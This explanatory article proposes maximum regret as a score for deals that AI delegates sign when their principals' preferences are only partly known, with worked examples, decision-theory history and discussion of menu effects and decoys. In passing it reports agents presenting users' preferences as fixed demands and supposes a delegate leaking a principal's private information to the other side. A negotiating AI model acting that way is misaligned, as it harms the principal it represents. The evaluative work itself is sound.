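# Maximum regret as a score for deals that AI delegates negotiate when the principal's preferences are only partly known

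## AI delegates and principals whose preferences are only partly known

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates for a person or organisation, the principal, and has the authority to accept a deal on the principal's behalf. It might buy a second-hand bicycle, settle the terms of a supply contract or divide a budget with another party's agent. Usually it works from a short description of what the principal wants that leaves much unspecified. The maximum regret of the resulting deal is the most the principal could have lost by taking it instead of the best available alternative, under any preferences compatible with the principal's statements. If this score is low, the principal cannot have lost much, whichever of those preferences are the true ones. Maximum regret comes from decision theory, where people use it to choose under incomplete preferences. Here it is used to score a choice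 that the delegate has already made.

### What delegates do

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compares delegation with two weaker kinds of help. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with the same language model behind each kind of help. An Advisor proposes a move, which the person can change or ignore. A Coach comments on a move the person has drafted. A Delegate makes the move itself, and the person can read its reasons but cannot veto it. When asked which kind they would want in another game, 44% of people chose the Advisor and only 19% the Delegate, although only the Delegate showed signs of raising a group's total gains.

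The fullest documented case outside a laboratory game is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week market among the company's staff. In December 2025 Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking back with the people they represented. Anthropic said it does not think real deployments should work this way. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

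In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and had an agent trade for them. The employees also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic attributed the market's shortfall mostly to what the agents did not know about the participants, and much less to how the agents traded.

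### Why a closed deal is hard to grade

Reaching an agreement is a poor sign of success on its own, since a negotiator can nearly always get one by conceding enough. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel and varied the model behind some of the agents. In one run, the seller's agent got $65 for a broken folding bike. In another, with a weaker model, the same seller got $38 from the same buyer. The $27 difference is visible only because Anthropic repeated the negotiation. A principal ordinarily sees one deal and has no other to compare it with.

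The employees did not notice the gap either. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. Twenty-eight of them had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker in the other, and 11 of those ranked the weaker model's bundle of trades higher. Anthropic suggests that people on the losing end may not realise it. That is plausible, but some of the 11 may have liked the goods better and cared little about a few dollars. We would need to know what each person valued, and how much, to tell whether they were mistaken.

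Price also leaves out other things that matter to principals. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and a lower price would not have made the purchase sensible. Another participant wanted an agent that colleagues would see as nice rather than as a haggler. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues cite research in which people's willingness to accept an agreement depends on their feelings about the material terms, themselves, the process and the relationship with the other side. A grade based only on the written terms leaves out the last three.

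Laboratory studies avoid this difficulty by assigning preferences to participants. Zhu and colleagues gave each player a private value for every chip colour, which they call an "objective ground truth". They could then divide a group's gains by the most it could have gained. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice in tests of AI negotiators, which is to write the absent user's preferences into the agent's instructions. Real principals provide no such list of preferences. As Baarslag and colleagues note, they are often unwilling or unable to answer many questions, and an agent that keeps asking wears them out.

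Besides being impatient, a principal may struggle to put a number on a preference. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier gives an example from procurement in his lecture notes, *2534 Lecture 3* (2014). A buyer invites bids from several suppliers, and software finds the cheapest way to split the work, at $57,500. The buyer objects that this gives too much business to one supplier, Joe. A new split with less for Joe costs $62,000. The buyer can react to either proposal but would struggle to say how much it is worth to cut Joe's share by one percentage point, which would settle the matter. Boutilier says buyers often repeat this process hundreds of times before they are satisfied.

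### From statements to a set of utility functions

A utility function assigns each deal a number, which is higher for deals the principal likes more. Most deals worth negotiating are multi-attribute, meaning they fix several terms at once, such as price, delivery date and guarantee. The simplest utility function for such a deal is additive. It gives each term a separate score and adds the scores together.

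In a hiring exercise in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the hiring manager gets up to 6,000 points for a low salary and up to 2,400 for a late starting date, so the best possible deal is worth 8,400. A salary of $110,000 earns 3,000 points and a July 15 start earns 1,800, for a total of 4,800. The points also show how much of one term the manager would trade for the other. Lowering the salary by $5,000 is worth 1,500 points, as much as moving the starting date two and a half steps later.

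It is often handier to score every attribute from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and to let weights that sum to 1 carry the importance:

*u*(deal) = *w*₁ × score₁ + *w*₂ × score₂ + … + *w*ₙ × scoreₙ

In Boutilier's example, a car buyer puts weight 0.2 on colour, 0.3 on the number of doors and 0.5 on power. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7 on these, so its utility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85.

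Additivity assumes that the value a person places on improving one term does not depend on the other terms, which may not hold. If early delivery of the bricks is useless to a builder unless the cement also comes early, the builder has no additive utility function over the two dates. More general forms score small groups of attributes together, and *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) uses one of them. The additive form is enough to explain how partial knowledge enters.

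A principal who wants a supply contract might care about price, delivery and guarantee, with unknown non-negative weights *p*, *d* and *g* that sum to 1. Each contract has three scores, listed in that order, so (1, 0, 0) is the cheapest possible contract, with the slowest delivery and the poorest guarantee. Each statement the principal makes rules out some weights.

| What the principal says | What it implies for the weights |
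|---|---|
| "The guarantee is a minor matter," which the delegate reads as at most a fifth of the total | *g* ≤ 0.2 |
| "Price matters about as much as delivery," which it reads as a difference of at most 0.1 | −0.1 ≤ *p* − *d* ≤ 0.1 |
| "I would take the contract (1, 0, 0) over a lottery with a 45% chance of the ideal contract and a 55% chance of the worst" | *p* ≥ 0.45 |
| "I prefer the contract (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) to the contract (0.6, 0.6, 0.6)" | 0.2*p* − 0.1*d* − 0.4*g* ≥ 0 |

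The first two rows are weight ranges, and the third is a bound on the utility of one deal. The ideal contract has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, so the lottery is worth 0.45 on average. The contract (1, 0, 0) has utility *p*, and the principal has said it is worth at least as much as the lottery. Boutilier and colleagues build most of their method on such questions because people find it easier to compare two things than to produce a number. The same kind of question can bound the score of a single term, for example when it is unclear how good a three-week delivery is.

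The last row is a comparison. Its constraint is that the utility of the preferred contract minus that of the other, (0.8 − 0.6)*p* + (0.5 − 0.6)*d* + (0.2 − 0.6)*g*, must not be negative. A choice from a longer list works the same way, and Boutilier points out that picking one option out of *k* yields *k* − 1 constraints. Even the procurement buyer supplies a constraint without answering the awkward question, because accepting the $62,000 split over the $57,500 one shows that having less business go to Joe was worth at least $4,500.

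The consistent set, written *U*, contains every utility function that satisfies all the constraints. In the example, it is a four-sided region of possible weights containing infinitely many functions. Its corners, in the order (*p*, *d*, *g*), are (0.55, 0.45, 0), (0.45, 0.55, 0), (0.45, 0.43, 0.12) and (0.48, 0.38, 0.14), with the last two rounded. The comparison also lowers the guarantee's maximum weight from 0.2 to about 0.14, even though the principal didn't mention the guarantee when making it. Each further answer either shrinks *U* or leaves it unchanged.

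The maximum regret score depends on how the principal's words are translated into inequalities. Someone chose to read "about as much" as a gap of at most 0.1 between weights. If the principal's real weights differ by 0.15, the true utility function lies outside *U*, and guarantees that hold for every function in *U* need not hold for the principal. Allowing a larger gap is safer but leaves more functions in *U*. The principal's answers can also be unstable. Boutilier describes an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for wine and chocolate, and those with numbers above 50 bid 60% to 120% more. Answers this unstable can contradict one another, in which case no function satisfies them all and *U* is empty. Boutilier and colleagues explicitly exclude inconsistent users from their analysis.

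### Which deals were available

The loss from a delegate's deal is measured against a set of alternative deals, written *A*. When a customer picks a product, *A* is easy to state. Boutilier and colleagues include every configuration that satisfies the hard constraints, such as the combinations of options that a manufacturer can build. In a negotiation, a second party must also agree to the deal.

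In the study of bargaining, a party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept before preferring no agreement. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that both parties would accept rather than walk away. Suppose the owner of the folding bike would have taken no less than $30 and the buyer would have paid no more than $80 (these two figures are invented). The zone then runs from $30 to $80. It includes both the $38 and $65 sales and doesn't show which price is better, but it does suggest how far the seller fell short at $38, since the buyer would have paid up to $42 more.

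With several attributes, the reservation value becomes a level of utility, often that of the principal's fallback, such as an existing offer from another supplier. Partial knowledge makes the principal's edge of the zone uncertain, because a contract can be better than the fallback under some functions in *U* and worse under others. The other edge is usually hidden, since counterparties have good reason to keep their limits private. The deal that the two agents reached does not show what was possible either. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) found in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* that pairs of agents often miss the best joint outcome even where each model can find it alone.

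Whether a statement goes into *U* or *A* also affects the score. "I would like delivery within two weeks" is a preference that restricts the weights, while "I cannot use anything that arrives after two weeks" is a requirement that removes deals. Some agents present a user's preference to the other side as a fixed condition, which Pan and colleagues call "preference hardening". If a grader made the same mistake, every slower contract would drop out of *A*, including any that the principal would gladly have taken for a lower price. The signed deal would then be compared with weaker alternatives, making the delegate's result look better than it should.

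Suppose we know *A*, and it contains just two contracts. The delegate signed (0.9, 0.4, 0.5), which is cheap and rather slow. The supplier would also have signed (0.5, 0.8, 0.5), which is more expensive but faster. With weights (0.55, 0.45, 0), the signed contract is worth 0.675 and the other 0.635, so the delegate chose well. But with weights (0.45, 0.55, 0), the signed contract is worth 0.625 and the other 0.665, so it chose badly. Both sets of weights belong to *U*, and the principal said nothing that favours either. What grade should the signed contract get when some functions in *U* rank it first and others rank it second?

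## How maximum regret scores a finished deal

The maximum regret of the signed contract is the most the principal could have lost by not getting a better one, under any preferences consistent with their statements. The faster contract is better by 0.4 × (*d* − *p*), where *d* and *p* are the weights the principal puts on delivery and price. Under the principal's statements, *d* can exceed *p* by at most 0.1, so the principal has lost at most 0.04, on a scale where the ideal contract is worth 1. The faster contract would also have scored 0.04, because *p* can exceed *d* by 0.1 too. The statements therefore don't favour either contract, and the choice between them matters little.

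### From states of the world to a person's preferences

The idea began in statistics. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces it to Abraham Wald, who in 1939 considered a person who must act without knowing the true state of the world. The loss from each action depends on that state. If the person has no probabilities for the states, Wald thought it reasonable to choose the action with the smallest maximum expected loss.

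Leonard Savage, another statistician, redefined loss as the gap between what a person gets from an act and what they could have got if they had known the true state. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, explains the change, and later authors cite his article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) for the resulting rule.

Savage illustrates the difference with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it loses 1 unit whether or not it is defective. Using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Someone who minimises the largest loss replaces the ladder, however strongly tests suggest that it is sound. Savage instead compares each choice with the better alternative, so using a defective ladder is 9 units worse than replacing it, and replacing a sound one is 2 units worse than using it. Because this method counts both mistakes, the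 test results can affect the choice.

Measuring losses this way also excludes whatever the person could not have changed. In another of Savage's examples, a player must guess about some coins and also pays a tax of 10 or receives a bonus of 20, depending on which coins they are. The tax and the bonus do not count toward the loss because no guess affects them. Similarly, if every supplier is expensive this year, a delegate's contract has low utility, but the high prices alone do not give it high regret.

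The word "regret" remained in use even though Savage avoided it. He thought it too emotional, and he worried that readers would assume the person finds out about the loss. The second worry applies to delegation, since the employees in Anthropic's market mostly failed to notice when a weaker model had got them worse prices.

In Savage's setting, people know what they want but are unsure about the world. Boutilier and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a decision system with known options and incomplete information about what its user wants. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, had already used it to decide which questions to ask a user. Savage came close to this version when he imagined a group whose members have the same tastes but different beliefs, and suggested choosing the act that minimizes the largest loss judged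 by any member. Replacing the members with candidate utility functions gives the modern rule.

Savage called his group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or a hundred do. The same complaint applies to the consistent set *U*, because a far-fetched utility function that the principal's statements only just allow can determine the score by itself. Boutilier and colleagues accept that many people find the approach too cautious and would rather put probabilities on the utility functions, but they reply that reasonable probabilities are very hard to obtain for a wide class of users, while bounds are much easier to get. They also report that clients in procurement wanted a guarantee about how much money they had left on the table and were not satisfied with good odds.

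### Pairwise, maximum and minimax regret

Let *x* be the deal we want to grade and *x*′ one alternative to it. The pairwise regret of *x* against *x*′ is the most by which *x*′ can beat *x* under any function in *U*:

*R*(*x*, *x*′, *U*) = max over *u* in *U* of [*u*(*x*′) − *u*(*x*)]

The maximum regret of *x* is its largest pairwise regret over the set of alternatives *A*:

*MR*(*x*, *U*) = max over *x*′ in *A* of *R*(*x*, *x*′, *U*)

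Minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret that any deal in *A* achieves:

*MMR*(*U*) = min over *x* in *A* of *MR*(*x*, *U*)

We can picture an adversary who tries to make the signed deal look as bad as possible. The adversary picks a utility function that the principal's statements allow, and then the deal that is best under that function. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) defines the quantity in this order, but the order doesn't affect the result because both steps look for a maximum. The function and deal that the adversary picks are together called the witness. A grader can show the witness to the principal to explain the score: "this other deal was available, and if your priorities were these, you lost this much".

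The signed deal belongs in *A*, since both sides evidently accepted it. Its pairwise regret against itself is 0, so including it means its maximum regret cannot be negative. The formulas do not require including it. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows the options someone chooses from to differ from the options used to measure regret. If a grader's list leaves out the signed deal, the score falls below 0 when that deal beats everything on the list under every function in *U*.

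All three definitions subtract utilities, so they require more than a ranking of deals. A complete ranking would identify the best deal. But Boutilier and colleagues point out that when a delegate may have signed a different deal, judging how good it was requires some information about how strongly the user prefers one thing to another.

### Grading someone else's choice

Minimax regret is normally a rule for choosing *x*. Boutilier and colleagues give a small example with five feasible options whose maximum regrets are 10, 7, 18, 15 and 15. The rule picks the second option because its maximum regret is the lowest, and the other four numbers are then no longer needed. To grade a delegate, we take its choice as given and look up the maximum regret of that option. A delegate that chose the third option would score 18, however it made the choice.

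*Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2003) is a precedent for this use. It describes a data centre where a central program, the provisioner, divides computing resources among several workload managers, each of which earns revenue from its share. Working out the revenue from even one possible share takes a lot of computation, so the provisioner asks about only a few. Its consistent set contains every revenue curve that passes through the answers and never falls as the share grows.

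The authors use maximum regret "to measure the quality of such an allocation". They also suggest quick ways to find allocations, though these may not have the lowest possible maximum regret. Their grades are still correct, because the calculation doesn't depend on how an allocation was found. The main difference from delegation is that the provisioner grades its own proposals to decide whether to ask more questions, whereas a principal or an outside tester would grade a delegate after it has signed a deal.

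Savage seriously doubted minimax as a rule for choosing, and said it could not be defended categorically. Suppose someone in the 1950s is offered an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under the rule, that person should flip a coin to pick a side, although betting against obsolescence is plainly the better investment. By the 1972 edition, Savage was listing minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

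His best argument for the rule was that people who follow it can point to the most they could lose. He thought this persuasive when that amount is small compared with what they might lose by choosing the other serious options. But the most someone could lose by an act doesn't depend on whether they accept the rule, so a grader can use maximum regret as a bound without accepting minimax regret as a theory of rational choice.

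### An example with three deals

Suppose a delegate could have signed any of three deals, P, Q or R. Each deal has a price score and a delivery score, both from 0 to 100. The principal's utility is *w* × price score + (1 − *w*) × delivery score. We know from the principal's statements only that *w* lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Deal | Price score | Delivery score | Utility at *w* = 0.3 | Utility at *w* = 0.7 |
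|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 30 | 45 | 65 |
| Q | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| R | 30 | 80 | 65 | 45 |

If the delegate signed P, the worst case is *w* = 0.3, where R would have been worth 65 and P is worth only 45. The maximum regret of P is therefore 20. The full set of pairwise regrets is:

| Signed deal | Regret against P | Regret against Q | Regret against R | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
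| P | 0 | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| Q | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| R | 20 | 7 | 0 | 20 |

We only had to check the two ends of the range, because the gap in utility between any two of the deals is a straight line in *w*, and a straight line over an interval is always highest at one of the ends. For example, the utility of P is 30 + 50*w* and the utility of R is 80 − 50*w*, so R beats P by 50 − 100*w*, which falls from 20 at *w* = 0.3 to −20 at *w* = 0.7. With more than two terms, the corners of *U* take the place of the ends, so four checks per pair would be enough for the supply contract. Larger problems need better algorithms.

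Q has the best score even though no value of *w* makes it the best deal. At *w* = 0.5, P and R are both worth 55, and moving *w* in either direction makes one of them worth more. The best deal is therefore always worth at least 55, while Q is always worth 52. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) shows a similar case with two kinds of cost, in which only two of the efficient options can be the best under a weighted sum, and the compromises between them never are.

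A common way to compare options under incomplete preferences is to keep those that are best for at least one admissible set of weights. That would eliminate Q and keep P and R. *Potential optimality and robust optimality in multiattribute decision analysis with incomplete information* (2013) warns that this test can mislead because it evaluates each option only under the weights that suit it best. Maximum regret scores each deal under the weights for which it falls furthest short of the best deal.

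Q may not be the best deal to have signed. P is better than Q whenever *w* is above 0.44, and R is better than Q whenever *w* is below 0.56. Each of these conditions covers 65% of the range, and between 0.44 and 0.56 the principal would prefer either deal to Q. Signing Q means accepting a certain loss of at least 3 units in exchange for capping the loss at 13. A principal who cares more about typical losses than extreme ones could reasonably turn it down, and Q would compare differently with P and R under other scores, such as the average loss.

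### What the score guarantees

The true loss is how far the signed deal falls short of the best alternative under the principal's actual utility function. If that function belongs to *U*, the true loss cannot be larger than the maximum regret, because the adversary could have picked that function and always picks the one that gives the largest shortfall.

The true loss can be much smaller than the maximum regret. Suppose the principal's actual *w* is 0.6. Then P is worth 60, Q is worth 52 and R is worth 50, so the true losses are 0 for P, 8 for Q and 10 for R. The scores were 20, 13 and 20, so P has a worse score than Q but a lower true loss. A low score guarantees that the true loss is small, but the true loss can also be small when the score is high. Boutilier and colleagues add that if someone does have probabilities for the functions in *U*, the expected loss cannot be more than the maximum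 regret either.

A score of 0 means the signed deal is at least as good as every alternative under every function in *U*, so the principal has nothing to regret even if the exact weights are never known.

Extra information can never raise a deal's score as long as *A* stays the same, because shrinking *U* leaves the adversary fewer functions to pick from. Suppose the principal adds that price matters at least as much as delivery, so that *w* is at least 0.5. R now beats P by at most 50 − 100 × 0.5 = 0, and P's maximum regret falls from 20 to 0. Q stays at 13 and R stays at 20, because their worst case was *w* = 0.7, which is still allowed. Minimax regret cannot rise either. Benabbou and colleagues rely on this in their method, which keeps asking the user to compare options until minimax regret falls below a chosen tolerance.

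If we learn the utility function completely, *U* contains a single function and the maximum regret is the true loss. Tests that assign payoffs to the negotiators can therefore measure regret directly. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) has AI agents agree contracts for catering, hotel cleaning or AI hosting. It reports regret separately for the customer and the supplier because their utilities are on different scales. Maximum regret is also a score for one party. The supplier in our example would have its own consistent set, and a deal that scores well for the principal may score badly for the supplier.

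A low score does not mean that we know the principal's preferences precisely. After the extra statement, P scores 0 although *w* could still be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. In a discussion of preferences over organ allocation, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the general point that a small regret over one set of options does not show that anyone has learned the person's utility function accurately. The bound generally does not carry over to a different set of options either, so a delegate whose last deal scored 0 may know too little to negotiate the next one.

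### When the guarantee fails

The bound is guaranteed only if the true utility function is in *U*. Suppose the grader misunderstood the principal, whose actual *w* is 0.2. P is then worth 40 and R is worth 70, so a principal with deal P has lost 30, which is more than P's score of 20. Q's true loss is smaller, at 18, but it also exceeds Q's score of 13.

The true function can also be missing because *U* has the wrong form. Our example assumes that the principal adds up weighted scores, but some people dislike lopsided deals. Benabbou and colleagues describe utility functions for them that give extra weight to the worse score. In the extreme case, the principal cares only about the worse score, so P and R are worth 30 each and Q is worth 52. The principal who got P has lost 22, which is again more than 20, and we could not have found this loss by trying different values of *w*.

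Even honest and consistent answers can lead to this mistake. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives an example with questions about lotteries, like the one we put to the buyer of the supply contract. The respondent's choices follow cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities when they judge gambles. An analyst who assumes that the respondent takes probabilities at face value turns a truthful answer into an inequality that the respondent's real utility function violates, so the set of functions the analyst considers possible leaves out the real one.

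Contradictory answers are easier to notice, since they leave *U* empty. Benabbou and colleagues describe a method, NEMO-II, that drops the oldest comparisons until some function fits the rest. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* considers allowing a fixed share of the answers to be wrong. Such repairs enlarge *U*, which makes the bound safer but can raise the score.

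A grader who suspects a misreading can recalculate the scores with a wider range. If the range is widened by 0.1 at each end, so that *w* may lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, P and R score 30 instead of 20, and Q scores 18 instead of 13. I would not put much trust in a low score that becomes high after such a small change.

### The lowest score that a delegate could get

If the delegate signs Q, the score is 13. This is the minimax regret for this *U* and this *A*, so even a perfectly loyal and competent delegate could not have achieved a lower score. Reporting both the maximum regret and its excess over the minimax regret is therefore useful.

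| Signed deal | Maximum regret | Excess over 13 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 7 |
| Q | 13 | 0 |
| R | 20 | 7 |

Under P, the principal could have lost as much as 20, and signing Q would have lowered that maximum by 7. The remaining 13 comes from the vagueness of the principal's statements and from the particular deals on offer. If the maximum regret is high and the excess is low, replacing the delegate won't help, but asking the principal more questions might. If the excess is high, it makes sense to ask why the delegate chose that deal.

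An excess of 0 does not show that the delegate did everything it could. Suppose it had asked the principal before signing whether price matters at least as much as delivery. If the answer is yes, P has a maximum regret of 0, and if the answer is no, R does. Either answer would have reduced the minimax regret from 13 to 0. A delegate that signs Q without asking still gets an excess of 0, because the calculation treats *U* as given.

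*From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a test of how well AI agents get information from people, uses regret to find the questions that matter. For each fact hidden from the agent, it calculates how much worse a decision could be if the agent doesn't learn that fact. The result is 0 when the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, so there is no point in asking about it. The result also depends on what else the agent knows. A similar calculation could show whether a delegate skipped an important question, though it would also have to account for the burden of interrupting the principal.

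Boutilier, Das and colleagues prove that if the managers' revenue can jump at some level of resources, then in some cases no finite number of questions brings the minimax regret below half of the largest possible jump.

The excess can also rise when *U* shrinks, which maximum regret cannot do. Once we know that *w* is at least 0.5, the minimax regret is 0. The excess of Q then rises from 0 to 13, although Q's maximum regret has not changed, and the excess of P falls from 7 to 0. So a grader has to say which statements went into *U*. We should judge the delegate's decision by what it knew, or could easily have found out, when it signed. If the principal explained the importance of price only afterwards, the smaller *U* gives a better idea of what the principal lost, but it would be unfair to hold the difference against the delegate.

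A positive excess doesn't prove disloyalty either, because the delegate may know something the grader doesn't. If the principal's past orders suggest that *w* is about 0.6, a loyal delegate will sign P, and the principal loses nothing if they are right. A grader who uses only the recorded statements will still find an excess of 7. A loyal delegate may also share Savage's doubts about the minimax rule and prefer a deal that is better over most of the range.

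If a delegate chooses at random, its plan can score better than Q even though the finished deal scores worse. Wald allowed people to choose by chance, and Savage illustrates this with a reader who flips a coin between two detective stories. Suppose our delegate flips a fair coin between P and R. At *w* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.7, it has an even chance of losing 20 or nothing, so the expected loss is 10. For values in between, the expected loss is smaller. Before the flip, then, the plan has a maximum expected loss of 10, which is better than Q's maximum regret of 13. After the flip, the principal has either P or R, each with a maximum regret of 20 and an excess of 7.

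Finally, maximum regret scores only the terms of a deal, so a low score does not show that the delegate met its other duties to the principal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain for a user under pressure, and it includes privacy and consent among those duties. A delegate could tell the supplier things that the principal wanted to keep private, then sign Q, and its excess would still be 0.

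## What theory proves about changing the set of alternatives

Suppose the supplier would also have signed a fourth deal, S, with a price score of 100 and a delivery score of 20. The principal's statements still put *w*, the weight on price, between 0.3 and 0.7. S is worth 44 at *w* = 0.3 and 76 at *w* = 0.7, where the best deal so far, P, is worth only 65. Adding S to *A* changes the scores as follows:

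| Signed deal | Loss at *w* = 0.3 | Loss at *w* = 0.7 | Maximum regret with S | Maximum regret without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| Q | 13 | 24 | 24 | 13 |
| R | 0 | 31 | 31 | 20 |
| S | 21 | 0 | 21 | not in *A* |

P now has the best score instead of Q, although neither deal has changed and the principal has said nothing new. P's excess over the lowest attainable score has fallen from 7 to 0, while Q's has risen from 0 to 4.

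In this example, the minimax regret rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) defines this principle as the requirement that adding an option not affect what a decision maker chooses unless the new option could itself be chosen. Adding S moves the rule's choice from Q to P, even though the rule would not choose S, whose score of 21 is worse than P's 20. Maximum regret is therefore menu-dependent, meaning that the order of two deals can change when a third is added or removed.

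Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give the example of a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes and doesn't know whether it has broken one or ten. The client will tolerate one. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, and going back for new cupcakes is worth 0. Opening the container to check lets the robot choose the better of these but lowers the payoff by 4,999, so checking is worth 5,001 if one is broken and −4,999 if ten are. Checking has a maximum regret of 4,999, compared with 10,000 for each of the other two options. Halpern and Leung then add an option with twice the gains and losses of carrying on. The maximum regret of checking rises to 14,999, while that of carrying on stays at 10,000, so carrying on becomes the best choice. The new option has a maximum regret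 of 20,000, so the rule of minimizing maximum regret does not choose it.

The robot is unsure about the cupcakes, whereas our grader is unsure about the principal's preferences, but the arithmetic is the same. Write *V*(*u*, *A*) for the utility of the best deal in *A* under the function *u*. Then we can rewrite the score as

*MR*(*x*, *U*) = max over *u* in *U* of [*V*(*u*, *A*) − *u*(*x*)]

so *A* affects the score only through *V*. Adding S raises *V* from 65 to 76 at *w* = 0.7 and leaves it at 65 at *w* = 0.3. P had lost nothing at *w* = 0.7, so it can lose 11 there without exceeding the 20 it loses at the other end. Q was already losing 13 at *w* = 0.7, and the extra 11 goes straight onto its score.

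### Which additions can change a score

Most additions to the set of alternatives don't change how minimax regret ranks the options already in it. Anderson and Zachary describe eight axioms by the economist Jörg Stoye that together imply minimax regret. One of them, which Halpern and Leung also use, is independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. It requires that adding an option not change the order of the others if, in every state of the world, some option already on the list is at least as good as the new one.

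Here the functions in *U* take the place of the states. If utilities are on a fixed scale, a new deal can change the scores of the deals already in *A* only if some *u* in *U* ranks it strictly above all of them. Otherwise *V* stays the same for every *u*, and so does every score. S meets this condition because it is the best deal whenever *w* is above about 0.46. If a grader instead rescales utilities by the best and worst deals in *A*, a new deal can also change the scores by changing the scale.

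A new deal can meet this condition without changing the maximum regret of any original deal. For example, a deal that scores 60 on both terms is worth 60 at every *w*. It is better than every original deal for *w* between 0.4 and 0.6, but P, Q and R keep their maximum regrets of 20, 13 and 20. Under additive utilities, the largest loss is at a corner of *U*, which here is an end of the range, so a new deal has to be strictly best at a corner to change any of these figures.

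A grader can therefore ignore any deal that is worse than another on every term, as (75, 25) is worse than P. The grader can also ignore Q when scoring P and R, even though neither beats Q on both terms, because no *w* makes Q the best deal.

A deal's excess over minimax regret can change even when its score does not. If *A* contains only P and R, both score 20, so the minimax regret is 20 and each has an excess of 0. Adding Q leaves both scores at 20 but lowers the minimax regret to 13, which gives each an excess of 7. A grader who reports the excess therefore has to look for good compromises as well as for the deals that are best at the corners.

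The other caution is that whether a deal is irrelevant depends on *U*. The deal (0, 92) is never best for *w* between 0.3 and 0.7. If the grader extends the range down to 0.2 as a precaution, (0, 92) becomes the best deal at *w* = 0.2, where it is worth 73.6 and R is worth 70. The maximum regret of P is then 33.6, but a grader who had already discarded (0, 92) would report 30.

### Decoys

Inferior options do affect what people choose. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) recounts an experiment in which 106 people could keep $6 or trade it for a good pen, and 36% took the pen. When another 115 people were also offered an unattractive pen, only 2% took it, but 46% took the good one. The unattractive pen is a decoy, an option that makes another look better by being plainly worse than it.

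This result conflicts with regularity, the condition that adding an option cannot make people more likely to choose one of the old ones. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* describes regularity as an assumption of several standard models of choice. Minimax regret violates it too, because adding S leads it to choose P, which it had rejected. But S has this effect only because it would be an excellent deal for a principal who cares mainly about price. A decoy is not the best deal for anyone, so it has no effect on maximum regret.

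Other relative scores lack this protection. Gulko and Leung propose a rule, maximin safety, that measures how far an option is above the worst one available instead of how far it is below the best. In their example, a buyer chooses between a travel camera, worth 4 on safari and 4 at the World Cup, and a sports camera, worth 2 and 6. The two tie at 2 on maximum regret and at 0 on safety. If a shop adds an obsolete camera worth 3 in both places, the regrets stay at 2, but the travel camera's safety rises to 1, so maximin safety now favors it.

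Gulko and Leung want this result because they are trying to explain how people behave, but it would be a bad property in a score for delegates. If we scored delegates by how far their deals were above the worst available deal, anyone could improve a delegate's standing by adding suitable bad deals to the list.

### How far an evaluator can steer the result

Maximum regret is harder to manipulate with bad deals than with attractive ones. Anderson and Zachary argue that if an option is strictly the best in even one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a new option that is extremely good in that scenario and very bad in all the others. Every existing option then has a huge regret in that scenario, but the one that was best there has the smallest. The new option isn't chosen because its regret in the other scenarios is even larger.

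Their argument assumes a finite number of scenarios and an option whose cost can be set freely in each. Negotiated deals cannot be varied so freely. With additive utilities, a deal's value is linear in *w*, so it cannot be very good at *w* = 0.7 and very bad at *w* = 0.69, and the scores of its terms have upper limits. An evaluator still has a lot of freedom within those limits. Let T be S with its two scores swapped, so that T scores 20 on price and 100 on delivery.

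| Deals in *A* | Score of P | Score of Q | Score of R | Lowest score in *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 20 | 13 | 20 | Q |
| P, Q, R, S | 20 | 24 | 31 | P |
| P, Q, R, T | 31 | 24 | 20 | R |
| P, Q, R, S, T | 31 | 24 | 31 | Q |

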